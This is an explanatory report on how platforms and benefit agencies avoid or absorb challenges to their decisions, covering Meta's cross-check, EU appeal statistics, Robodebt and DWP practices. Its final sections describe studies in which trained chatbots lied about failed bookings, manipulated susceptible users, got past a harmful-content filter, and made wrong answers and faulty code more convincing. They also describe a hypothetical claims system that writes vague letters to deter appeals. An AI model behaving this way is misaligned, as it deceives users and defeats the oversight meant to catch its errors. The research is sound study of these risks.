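The estimated chance of a mistake is close to what this report calls overturn probability, and using it can help users who would never appeal. But the most heavily weighted factors were the sensitivity of the topic and of the poster, and the poster's sensitivity depends partly on how far up the company a complaint would go.

Meta did not have enough reviewers for all the high-scoring posts waiting for a second review, and the regional teams had to deal with listed users first. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta carried out its original decision. In early 2022, reviewers reversed 70–80% of the decisions they examined. Meta therefore probably removed many of the unreviewed posts by mistake, even though its own software had selected them for a second review.

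Meta also has a system that looks for likely mistakes after Meta has acted on a post, as the Oversight Board explains in a case decision. In another system, Dynamic Multi Review, several reviewers judge the same case and Meta takes the majority view.

| Meta's system | How it selects cases | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| List-based cross-check | Who posted the content | Delays the first decision until staff review it |
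| General Secondary Review | The ranker's score | Ranks cases for review and delays the first decision for a few days |
| High Impact False Positive Override | Signs of a possible mistake | Sends cases for review after Meta has acted |
| Dynamic Multi Review | Factors such as views and potential harm | Adds reviewers before the final decision |
| "Technical corrections" | A particular account and type of violation | Blocks the first decision automatically |

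Only the last of these changes the outcome without a new review. For example, Meta uses it when its spam filter flags reputable publishers because they post so often. In 2022, Meta was blocking about a thousand actions a day this way.

None of these descriptions mentions an estimate of whether a user will appeal. The sensitivity of the poster could partly serve as such an estimate, because people who can reach an executive are probably more likely to complain. For other large platforms, the evidence discussed below is mostly complaint statistics, which can't show whether a platform predicted those complaints.

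### What has changed since 2022

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, declined five and said it would consider the remaining one. It promised to clear the backlog and, where possible, to separate users it protects for business reasons from those it protects in the public interest. It refused to mark protected accounts publicly, arguing that this would attract attackers. It also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained while awaiting review.

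One of Meta's objections was to the Board's suggestion that it act faster on kinds of posts for which reviewers rarely reversed the first decision, such as posts in a particular language or under a particular rule. Meta replied that using past reversal rates like this could create a presumption of guilt before anyone had reviewed the post. This is a sensible worry, since low reversal rates in a language might only mean that Meta has few reviewers who understand it. The ranker's estimate of how likely a decision is to be wrong presumably also draws on past decisions, but Meta uses it to choose which decisions to review again, which carries less risk for the user.

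The Oversight Board later reported that Meta had cleared the cross-check backlogs and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. In March 2025, Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, according to the company's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (Meta, 2026) describes Meta starting to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules, so the Board's 2022 figures may not reflect how the system works now.

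### Restrictions that users may not notice

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. This is often called demotion, or shadow banning when the platform doesn't tell the user. The author can still see the post and may assume that nobody found it interesting. Choosing demotion because the author is less likely to notice and complain would be evasive use, much like an insurer choosing a ground for denial that is harder to appeal.

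Suppose a platform acts against 1,000 posts, 400 of which break no rules. If it removes them and notifies the users who wrote them, perhaps 100 of the 400 users who broke no rules appeal and get their posts back, which leaves 300 mistakes. If it demotes the same posts without telling the users, probably nobody appeals, so all 400 mistakes remain and none appears in the platform's complaint statistics.

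Demotion also has legitimate uses. It restricts speech less than removal and can limit harm while a reviewer decides what to do. The Oversight Board recommended it as one way to handle some posts waiting for cross-check, and Meta replied that it already reduced the visibility of some harmful content awaiting that review. Nothing in the recommendation or Meta's reply suggests that Meta chose demotion to avoid appeals.

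European users have a right to challenge demotion. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the main outside dispute bodies, handles disputes about six social media platforms but only started accepting cases about demoted content in March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its figures for the year to that month therefore contain almost no information about demotion.

Some indirect evidence suggests that platforms explain their restrictions badly. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints in 2025 about possible breaches of the EU's platform rules, mostly about inadequate reasons for account suspensions and unclear removals, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. But those users knew that something had happened to their account or post. Estimating how often platforms notify users of demotions would require comparing a platform's internal log of demotions with the notices it sent,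 which neither the regulator's complaints nor the Appeals Centre's cases allow.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their content or accounts, including when a platform demotes content. Users can then complain to the platform for free. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually at little or no cost, or go to court. These rights also apply to people who report a post and object when the platform leaves it up.

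The platform may use software alone to make its first decision, but not to decide a complaint. A person who complains therefore gets some human involvement, which a person who accepts the decision may never get. It's unclear how well regulators enforce the rule. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) records a written question from January 2026 about how the European Commission enforces it.

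Some users struggle to complain at all. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, found that platforms sometimes gave no reference number for a report or had no internal complaint procedure.

The DSA also lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file clearly unfounded ones. This can free reviewers for real disputes, but it can also shut out persistent users who are sometimes right. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* shows that YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, 92% of the total for all the very large platforms. YouTube reported about 7 million internal complaints in the same period. Without a sample of the complaints behind the suspensions, we can't tell how many were unfounded.

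### How often complaints succeed

European platforms must now publish their complaint figures in a common format. Maynard's tally uses the first set of these reports. The other figures come from the European Commission and Appeals Centre Europe.

| Source | What it counts | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 165 million internal appeals over about two years | 30% |
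| Maynard | 45.3 million internal complaints, second half of 2025 | 39% |
| European Commission | Outside disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| Maynard | 7,770 outside disputes, second half of 2025 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 outside disputes in which it saw the content, April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals of moderation decisions as evidence that the law is helping users. This total includes only corrected mistakes, so it doesn't show how many mistakes users accepted.

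Internal reversal rates vary widely. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users contested in the second half of 2025, while YouTube reversed about 10%. Online shops tended to reverse more, and the retailer SHEIN reversed 94%. A low rate could mean that a platform made few errors, received many weak complaints or was reluctant to admit mistakes. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without giving their outcomes, so the 39% average excludes them.

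Users took only 14,989 disputes outside the platforms in that half-year, roughly one for every 1,800 internal complaints that Maynard counts as rejected. A platform that cared only about outside rulings could therefore ignore almost every user whose complaint it had rejected.

The 85% loss rate for platforms probably reflects many cases that nobody examined on their merits, so it does not by itself show that platforms wrongly reject most complaints. Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default when a platform does not send the disputed content, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. When it did see the content, it ruled against the platform 59% of the time overall and 52% of the time when the user was contesting a removal.

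Organised complainants can reveal mistakes that individual users wouldn't. The Slovak group digiQ sent the Appeals Centre posts, most of them in Slovak, that platforms had left up despite reports of hate speech. The Centre ruled against the platform in 84% of the cases where it saw the content. Because digiQ chose which posts to dispute, this isn't an error rate for Slovak moderation. But a platform that relied on ordinary complaints might have missed the pattern.

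### Reversals before an outside ruling

When a user takes a dispute to an outside body, the platform sees the user's explanation and can reverse its decision before the body rules. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, a German dispute body, according to its 2025 report. One platform conceded more than half of its cases, while another conceded about 2%. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, report that platforms conceded 16 of 165 cases at a second body, CEAH.

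An early reversal gets the user's post or account back sooner, and the user's explanation may contain facts that the platform didn't have. But the dispute body then issues no reasoned decision that other users could learn from. The wide variation between platforms suggests that their policies on conceding differ, though they may also receive different kinds of disputes. None of these figures shows that a platform predicted which cases it would lose, since it could be reviewing cases more carefully once users take them to an outside body.

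A platform can also avoid a ruling on the merits by not sending the disputed content to the outside body reviewing the case. Meta sent content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to Appeals Centre Europe. If the platform doesn't send the content, the user can win by default, but outside rulings under the DSA don't bind the platform, so the account may stay suspended. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content or that the dispute fell outside the law. YouTube at first sent the Centre nothing and blamed inadequate privacy safeguards, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. YouTube has since signed a data-sharing agreement and begun to send content.

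Withholding content has a financial cost, because the platform generally pays the dispute body's fees when the user wins. But losing has few other consequences for the platform if it can ignore the result. Eder and colleagues report that, among the User Rights cases, the final outcome matched what the body had recommended or accepted in almost 90% of those involving TikTok but only about 13% of those involving Meta.

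Meta cannot as easily avoid a ruling from its own Oversight Board. It often reverses its decision after the Board selects a case, but the Board can still publish a short decision explaining what went wrong. According to Meta, the Board issued 19 of these summary decisions and 32 full ones in 2024. In its 2022 opinion, the Board recalled that Meta had wrongly removed a post about breast cancer symptoms and, after several human reviews, an Indigenous artist's work. Meta called both removals mistakes only after the Board brought the cases to its attention.

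## Do benefit agencies avoid rulings against their own systems?

A benefit agency that loses an appeal about one person's money has to pay that person, but if a court rules that the agency's method was unlawful, it may have to pay everyone it used the method on. An agency with a legally doubtful method may therefore prefer to lose cases one at a time. Australia's Department of Human Services did this for more than two years with Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Its lawyers could read the rulings against it and advise whether to appeal, so it didn't need a model to predict challenges.

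### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Many Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings affect their payment for that fortnight. The tax office holds annual earnings figures from their employers. Robodebt, which began in 2015, spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her wages look like $500 a fortnight, even in the 13 when she earned nothing. The department would ask her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or her explanation didn't satisfy the department, it would assume it had overpaid her and add a 10% "recovery fee" (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill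 to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*).

The department had early warnings. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated from averages differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand, according to a summary that DFAT, Australia's foreign affairs department, released of the later public inquiry. That year a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the method might be inconsistent with the law. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Under the scheme's rules, people who did not respond ended up with a debt.

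Before Robodebt, staff checked the most suspicious files by hand and raised about 20,000 debts a year. The automated scheme raised 20,000 a week. It eventually produced 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026). The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the department wrongly recovered more than $750 million, and that several people took their own lives while it was pursuing them for false debts.

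### What the tribunal decided

By Carney's calculation, only about one in 2,000 of these debts reached the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. People first had to go through two rounds of internal review, one of which the law did not require. Carney also describes a deliberate practice of refusing or delaying the final decision that a person needed before going to the tribunal.

The tribunal had two tiers. The first held private hearings, usually with only the claimant present, and did not publish its decisions in welfare cases. The losing side could ask for a fresh hearing at the second tier, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published the result.

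Carney, a law professor, was also a member of the first tier. In a Robodebt case in March 2017, he required the department to make submissions on particular questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged income could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law.

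Other members reached similar conclusions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. Averaging failed in roughly four-fifths of these decisions. Carney gives a figure of about 210 rather than 431, but he seems to count only rulings that the scheme was unlawful, while the 431 include cases in which the tribunal simply wasn't satisfied that the debt was accurate. The 114 decisions support the department less than they appear to because, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the inquiry found that they were made without considering the laws that might make averaging unlawful.

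These rulings also cast doubt on debts that nobody had appealed, because the department had used the same faulty method for those debts.

### Losing without appealing

When tribunal members ruled against income averaging, the department never appealed to the second tier. Its lawyers found no error of law in the rulings and concluded that it had no grounds to appeal. The department still kept averaging other people's incomes, on the basis that not every tribunal member had rejected the practice.

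These positions are hard to reconcile. If the rulings were right, the department had no basis for thousands of other debts. If it thought they were wrong, it should have appealed, and the disagreement among members gave it another reason to seek a ruling from the second tier. Carney calls the department's behaviour "administrative non-acquiescence", which means obeying a ruling in one case while refusing to apply its reasoning to anyone else. In later cases, the department also didn't tell the tribunal about Carney's decision, although, as Kyrou explains, its duty to litigate fairly required it to.

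In May 2018 someone in the department recommended against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. This is direct evidence that an official considered how a ruling would affect all the other debts.

Some officials may not have read the rulings. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had never read Carney's ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. She agreed that the department would have had to appeal if it disagreed with rulings that wiped out debts, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). One of her colleagues had warned in an email that leaving such a ruling unappealed would "open up Pandora's box". The inquiry found that nobody had told the head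 of the department about the adverse rulings. It recommended a system for identifying decisions that raise significant legal issues and bringing them to senior officials.

The scheme also passed an outside investigation in April 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It found, on the balance of probabilities, that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and it cleared the four other people investigated.

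Robodebt ended after claimants went to court. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court with help from a public legal service, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from robo-debt*. Timpano reports in *Here's What You Need to Know about Robodebt* that when a Melbourne woman sued there, the department dropped her debt, which can leave the court with nothing to decide. But in September the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and in November the department stopped the scheme. The court found it unlawful in Amato's case on 27 November, two years and eight months after Carney's ruling.

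### What it was worth to avoid a ruling

The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, or about $2,200 per debt. If the debts in the 431 adverse decisions were average in size, giving them all up cost about $950,000. A ruling against the method put the full $1.751 billion at risk.

In the payoff formula from earlier, *k* is any extra cost of losing a challenge. When the department lost in private and didn't appeal, *k* was close to zero. In a public test of averaging, *k* would have been the value of all the other debts that depended on averaging. Even with a 1% chance of losing, the expected cost of such a test would have been $17.5 million, so defending a single $2,200 debt that way made no financial sense.

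A claimant who gets her $2,200 back gains nothing by continuing the case for other people's benefit, but the agency has a stake in the ruling because it will face the same argument again. This imbalance is central to Marc Galanter's theory of repeat litigants.

Avoiding a ruling only postponed the cost, and probably increased it, because the department kept raising debts that it later had to cancel. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million in compensation for the scheme's victims.

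### Britain's 80% measure

Since 2013, claimants in Britain who dispute a decision by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have had to ask it to reconsider before they can go to a tribunal. This step is called mandatory reconsideration. In a 2017 reply to a freedom of information request, the DWP disclosed two key measures it used to monitor the process. Staff were to clear 90% of reconsideration requests within a target time, and "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". A welfare advisers' forum reproduced the reply under the title *KPI's for mandatory reconsideration*.

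In the year to March 2017, staff cleared only 70.2% of requests in time but upheld 87.5% of decisions. *Outrageous interference with rule of law* (2017) quotes Henry Brooke, a former judge, calling the measure an "absolutely outrageous interference" with the rule of law.

Ministers said critics had misunderstood the 80% figure. According to Newton (2017), in *Social Security Benefits*, it was an internal measure for spotting areas where first decisions were poor, and was never a target. This is a reasonable use for such a figure, because if reviewers in one office overturned half the decisions they saw, a manager would want to know why.

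But the figure also improves when reviewers stop looking carefully. Parliament's Work and Pensions Committee had heard that staff were under pressure to "turn out numbers" and that reviews simply "rubber stamp" the first decision, according to the committee's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process*. A reviewer who knew about the 80% measure had a reason to uphold a doubtful decision, whatever it was for.

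At the time, 63% of claimants who went on to a tribunal won, according to the advice site Benefits and Work's *DWP staff expected to turn down 80% of mandatory reconsiderations*. Careless reviews could explain that rate, but people with strong cases were also probably more likely to continue, and some may have brought evidence that the reviewer never saw. The DWP dropped the measure after the committee raised its concerns, and in January 2018 a minister told Parliament that it was no longer in use (Buscombe, 2018, *Social Security Benefits*).

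### Offers by telephone

The DWP also tried to settle appeals before they reached a tribunal. A disabled woman known as K applied in 2019 for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability, and received only a small award. She asked the DWP to reconsider, without success, and then appealed. The DWP phoned her from a withheld number and offered her somewhat more, but less than the full amount. According to Public Law Project's *DWP to stop cold calling disabled people to make low benefit offers*, the caller gave her an hour to decide, told her that "tribunals are not very nice to go to" and warned that she could lose her whole award there. K's mother handled her finances, but the DWP called back before K could speak to her. K accepted, not knowing that she could still appeal.

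Under the DWP's policy, a claimant could not accept the increase and continue the appeal. If a claimant wanted more than the offer and continued the appeal, the DWP left the original decision in place, according to JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*. The DWP could therefore withhold money it believed the claimant was entitled to until the hearing. The US rules on informal remand, described earlier, don't allow an agency to end an appeal with a partial award.

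An invented example shows why people accept such offers. A claimant receives £30 a week but is entitled to £150, and the DWP offers £90. If she has a 63% chance of winning the full amount and would otherwise keep her £30, the hearing is worth about £106 a week to her on average, so she should refuse. If she thinks she has only a 40% chance and would lose the £30 as well if she failed, the hearing seems to be worth £60 a week, so £90 looks generous. The caller doesn't need to know anything about her, because a discouraging remark about tribunals could lower anyone's estimate of their chances.

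Other claimants had experiences similar to K's. The sight-loss charity RNIB found that its clients were offered less than their legal entitlement in all but two cases. It also reported that about 80% of the telephone offers went directly to claimants when the DWP should have contacted their representatives first. Charities gathered these cases for a campaign, so they can't show how common low offers were across the country. The cases also don't suggest that the DWP predicted which claimants would accept a low offer.

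K asked the High Court to rule on the practice. The DWP refused for more than a year to change it, then settled the day before the July 2021 hearing, agreeing to rewrite its guidance and retrain staff. It told the Law Gazette that it contacted people when new evidence allowed it to increase an award, and that they could always continue their appeal or challenge the new decision. It had also stopped calling when a hearing was imminent.

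The DWP's explanation would justify calling someone with a better offer, but not setting a one-hour deadline or bypassing a representative. The right to appeal again was of little use to K because nobody told her about it. Because the case settled, the court never ruled on whether the calls were lawful. But the DWP agreed to change how it treated everyone, unlike the Australian department when it lost at the tribunal.

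### Checking decisions before anyone appeals

The US Social Security Administration has tried to catch errors earlier with Insight, software that checks judges' decisions on disability claims. It flags places where a decision may contradict itself or depart from agency policy, and links to the relevant policy. For example, a judge might find that a claimant can stand for only two hours a day, but also that he can return to a job that requires standing for most of the day. A person decides what to do about each flagged problem.

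Analysts in the appeals office ran the tool on decisions that claimants had appealed and on some chosen for quality review. ACT-IAC's *Insight* explains that hearing office staff who write decisions for the judges could also run it on a draft and fix a problem before the decision reached the claimant.

*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) reports the results of the appeals office's five-month study of about 50,000 cases.

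| Appeals office | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst over quality | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Analysts who used Insight also finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average. But its use was voluntary, so the analysts who chose it may have been more careful and might have done better work anyway.

In a survey by the inspector general, 219 of 274 users said that Insight's flags were accurate. One user, however, had found several legal errors that Insight had missed in a decision. The agency's policy office had not checked whether the flags matched its disability policy.

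There is less evidence about drafts, where the software could do the most good. The hearing offices counted how often staff used Insight but did not measure whether decisions improved or whether the appeals office sent fewer of them back. They also didn't record what happened after Insight flagged a draft. A writer can respond to a contradiction by asking the judge to reconsider the outcome, or by rewording the paragraph so that the same denial is harder to overturn.

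Even so, Insight is designed to correct errors. It examines the decision, and nothing in the inspector general's description suggests that it estimates whether the claimant will object. If it finds a real error in a draft denial and the judge corrects the result, the correction helps claimants who would never have appealed just as much as it helps those with lawyers.

In 2019, the hearing offices required writers to use Insight only for fully favourable decisions, in which the claimant had won. Correcting errors in these decisions can still help claimants, because the appeals office checks a random sample before payment and can reverse them or send them back. But people facing a wrongful denial needed the check more. The agency planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable decisions after reviewing Insight's flags and studying whether the software added value.

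### When conceding early helps, and when it hides the problem

Agencies have a good argument for conceding early the cases they would probably lose. In January 2019 the average wait for a Social Security disability hearing was 532 days, with 779,069 cases pending. A claimant who can't pay the rent is better off with the right award now than with a favourable ruling in a year and a half, and every case that settles shortens the queue for other claimants.

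This argument works well when the mistake affects only one person. If a claimant sends in a medical report that the first official never saw, the agency should pay at once, because a tribunal's ruling on that report would help nobody else. The argument is much weaker when the mistake is in the method. Australians who won at the tribunal had their debts cancelled, while the department kept sending demands to other people whose earnings it had averaged in the same way.

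Better checking of individual decisions wouldn't solve this. Software like Insight compares a decision with the agency's own policy, so it would not have flagged a Robodebt demand as long as the department had done the averaging correctly. Insight does link to notices explaining how Social Security will apply appeals court rulings that conflict with its national policy, but those notices exist only because somebody took a case far enough to get a ruling.

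A later Australian ruling did affect other people. Carney reports that in 2024 a senior tribunal panel found that the department had apparently assigned a claimant's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and that officials suspended recovery of the other affected debts. The following year, another dispute over how to calculate welfare debts was before the Federal Court as a test case. Legal Aid NSW's *Legal Aid intervenes in Centrelink test case* (2025) describes the organisation joining the case to argue that the department's proposed method was unfair and inaccurate.

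A department can still avoid such a ruling by settling. Australia replaced its tribunal in 2024, and the president of the new one can send an important case to a senior panel, whose decisions other members generally have to consider. Kyrou acknowledges that the department could offer the claimant good terms before the panel decides, and that the panel would then probably just approve the settlement. The president could still report the problem to ministers and to an advisory council, so paying one claimant would no longer be enough to hide it. But the council doesn't have to investigate, and it declined to open an inquiry into the first issue the tribunal referred to it, the one about earnings in the wrong fortnights.

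## Can a system learn to avoid challenges without being told to?

An official who advises against an appeal, or a manager who wants 80% of decisions upheld, can roughly foresee the result. But a model can also learn to favour decisions that nobody contests without anyone intending it, most simply from the records used to train it.

### When silence counts as a correct decision

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests from patients of small clinics and 1,000 from patients of large hospitals. In each group, 30% of the denials are wrongful. The hospitals employ staff to file appeals, so their patients appeal 50% of denials, while small-clinic patients appeal 5%. Assume people with good and bad cases within each group are equally likely to appeal, and that reviewers reverse every wrongful denial they see.

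Reviewers will then reverse 150 of the hospital patients' denials and 15 of the small-clinic patients'. If the insurer records a denial as a mistake only when a reviewer reverses it, its records will show an error rate of 15% for hospital patients and 1.5% for small-clinic patients. A model trained on these records learns that denials of small-clinic patients are one-tenth as likely to be mistakes. In fact, denials in both groups are equally likely to be wrong, and only the chance of reversal differs.

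This is a form of the selective labels problem described earlier. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) attributes the name to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Public services can have the same problem. For example, staff at a child protection hotline learn how a case turned out only if they decide to take it further (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021).

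D'Amour points out that the two kinds of mistake in lending hurt different people. A bad loan costs the lender money and appears in its data, but a wrongly refused loan mostly hurts the applicant, and the lender's data doesn't show the mistake. An insurer's mistakes divide in much the same way, depending on whether they are appealed.

The insurer could avoid the tenfold error by training the model only on denials that people appealed. In the example, reviewers reversed 30% of the appeals in both groups, which matches the true error rate. But this works only because incorrect and correct denials were equally likely to be appealed. If small clinics appealed only their clearest cases, so that 40 of their 50 appeals succeeded, the model would estimate their error rate at 80% and treat their denials as riskier.

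Another remedy is to adjust for the missing appeals. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes methods for data in which only some of the true cases are labeled. For example, an illness may be recorded only if the sick person sees a doctor, which can depend on their income and how bad their symptoms are. The methods use the probability that a true case is labeled, which here is the probability that someone appeals a wrongful denial. Dividing the recorded 1.5% by this probability, 5%, gives the correct 30%.

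The insurer knows only how often patients appeal denials in general, not how often they appeal wrongful ones. Suppose small-clinic patients appeal 10% of their wrongful denials and about 3% of the sound ones. The overall appeal rate is still about 5%, but the records now show an error rate of 3%. Dividing that by the 5% appeal rate gives 60%, twice the true figure.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions under which the available data do give an exact answer. Among cases that look alike in the records, the missing outcomes must resemble the known ones, and every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. Appeals could easily fail the first condition. For example, a patient may appeal because her daughter, a nurse, can tell that the denial is wrong, and the insurer's file won't mention the daughter. Re-reviewing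 a random sample of unappealed denials would supply the missing outcomes directly.

### How retraining can make the error worse

Now suppose the insurer acts on what the model has learned. It wants fewer reversals but the same total number of denials, so it denies fewer requests from hospital patients and more from small-clinic patients. Of the hospital denials, 30% are still wrongful. Of the 500 extra small-clinic denials, 60% are wrongful, because the insurer had already denied the weaker requests.

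| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denials of hospital patients | 1,000 | 500 |
| Denials of small-clinic patients | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Wrongful denials in total | 600 | 750 |
| Reversals on appeal | 165 | 105 |

Reversals fall by more than a third while wrongful denials rise by a quarter. The recorded error rate for small-clinic patients rises from 1.5% to only 2%, far below the 15% for hospital patients, so a model retrained on the new records would still rate small-clinic patients as much safer to deny. The insurer could repeat the shift and see reversals fall again.

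The model in this example only makes predictions. People chose to act on them and could have used them differently. Results affect a system trained by reinforcement learning more directly. It receives a score for what happens after it acts, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more common.

### What a penalty for reversals rewards

Imagine software that decides claims, writes the letters and loses a point each time a reviewer reverses one of its denials. Training might proceed as follows:

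1. The software handles many similar claims in slightly different ways.
2. The insurer waits for any appeals and records the points lost.
3. Training makes the ways that lost fewer points more likely.
4. The updated software handles the next set of claims, and the process repeats.

For each denial, the expected loss is *a* × *w*, the chance of a successful appeal. The software can reduce this loss by denying fewer valid claims, which lowers *w*, or by doing anything that makes people less likely to appeal, which lowers *a*. Both improve the score equally if they reduce *a* × *w* by the same amount.

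Suppose 30% of the software's denials are wrongful. When its letters name the missing document, 20% of patients appeal, which leads to 6 reversals for every 100 denials. When the letters cite a policy clause instead, only 8% appeal, which leads to 2.4 reversals. If the software kept the clear letter but checked files carefully enough to halve its wrongful denials, there would be 3 reversals. The vague letter costs nothing to send and scores better than the more careful checking.

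Software could avoid every reversal by approving every claim, so an insurer would probably reward it for savings as well. Denying claims would then raise the software's score, and discouraging appeals would be an easy way to keep reversals from lowering it.

The action that scores best can also depend on the person. Ruth and Daniel, the patients from earlier, have equally strong claims, but a vague letter might annoy Ruth and raise her chance of appealing from 90% to 95%, while lowering Daniel's from 5% to 1%. If the software has any information that distinguishes them, it will score best by sending Ruth the clear letter and Daniel the vague one. It can learn to do this from the scores of enough similar cases, without being told that Daniel is ill or that illness makes people give up.

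### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

The closest experiments to this involve chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and retrained the chatbot on them. They mainly used a small model from Meta that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at the start.

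In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or carried on as if it had never tried. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. These users lacked the information they needed to complain, like a patient who never learns why a claim failed.

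In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The minority's background information suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave appropriate advice to the rest. It did so even when the researchers didn't tell it that these users were gullible.

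Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. An insurer that banned misleading letters might have a similar problem if its software could still choose when to send letters.

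These results depend on how the researchers designed the simulated users. They gave some users reasons to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small susceptible group, but they can't show how many real people would respond this way. The problem also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large as the original model.

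### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a model to get high scores from a second model that imitates human ratings. The researchers did this for questions about long passages. For programming, they rewarded the model when its code passed two simple tests, because people tend to check code with tests like these.

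Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about the passages, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
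| Passages, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. It fell by 1.8 points when they were trained on general chatbot ratings, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The trained models defended wrong answers better, using more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

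The reward seems to be the cause. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers.

In terms of appeals, this training lowered *w* without making the decisions any better. An insurer could have the same problem if it trained software to write denials that reviewers uphold. The software might learn to deny only weak claims, but it might also learn to write denials whose flaws are hard to find. The comparison isn't exact, since a patient who appeals can send new evidence and answer the insurer's argument. Wen's evaluators could check the passage, but they didn't hear an opposing argument.

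### Later results from chatbots in use

The more recent *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found similar problems. It measured empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, but it also made all four more common in a set of marketplace conversations. Paltering would be a particular concern in denial letters, because a letter could state every rule accurately but not mention the one document that would win the appeal.

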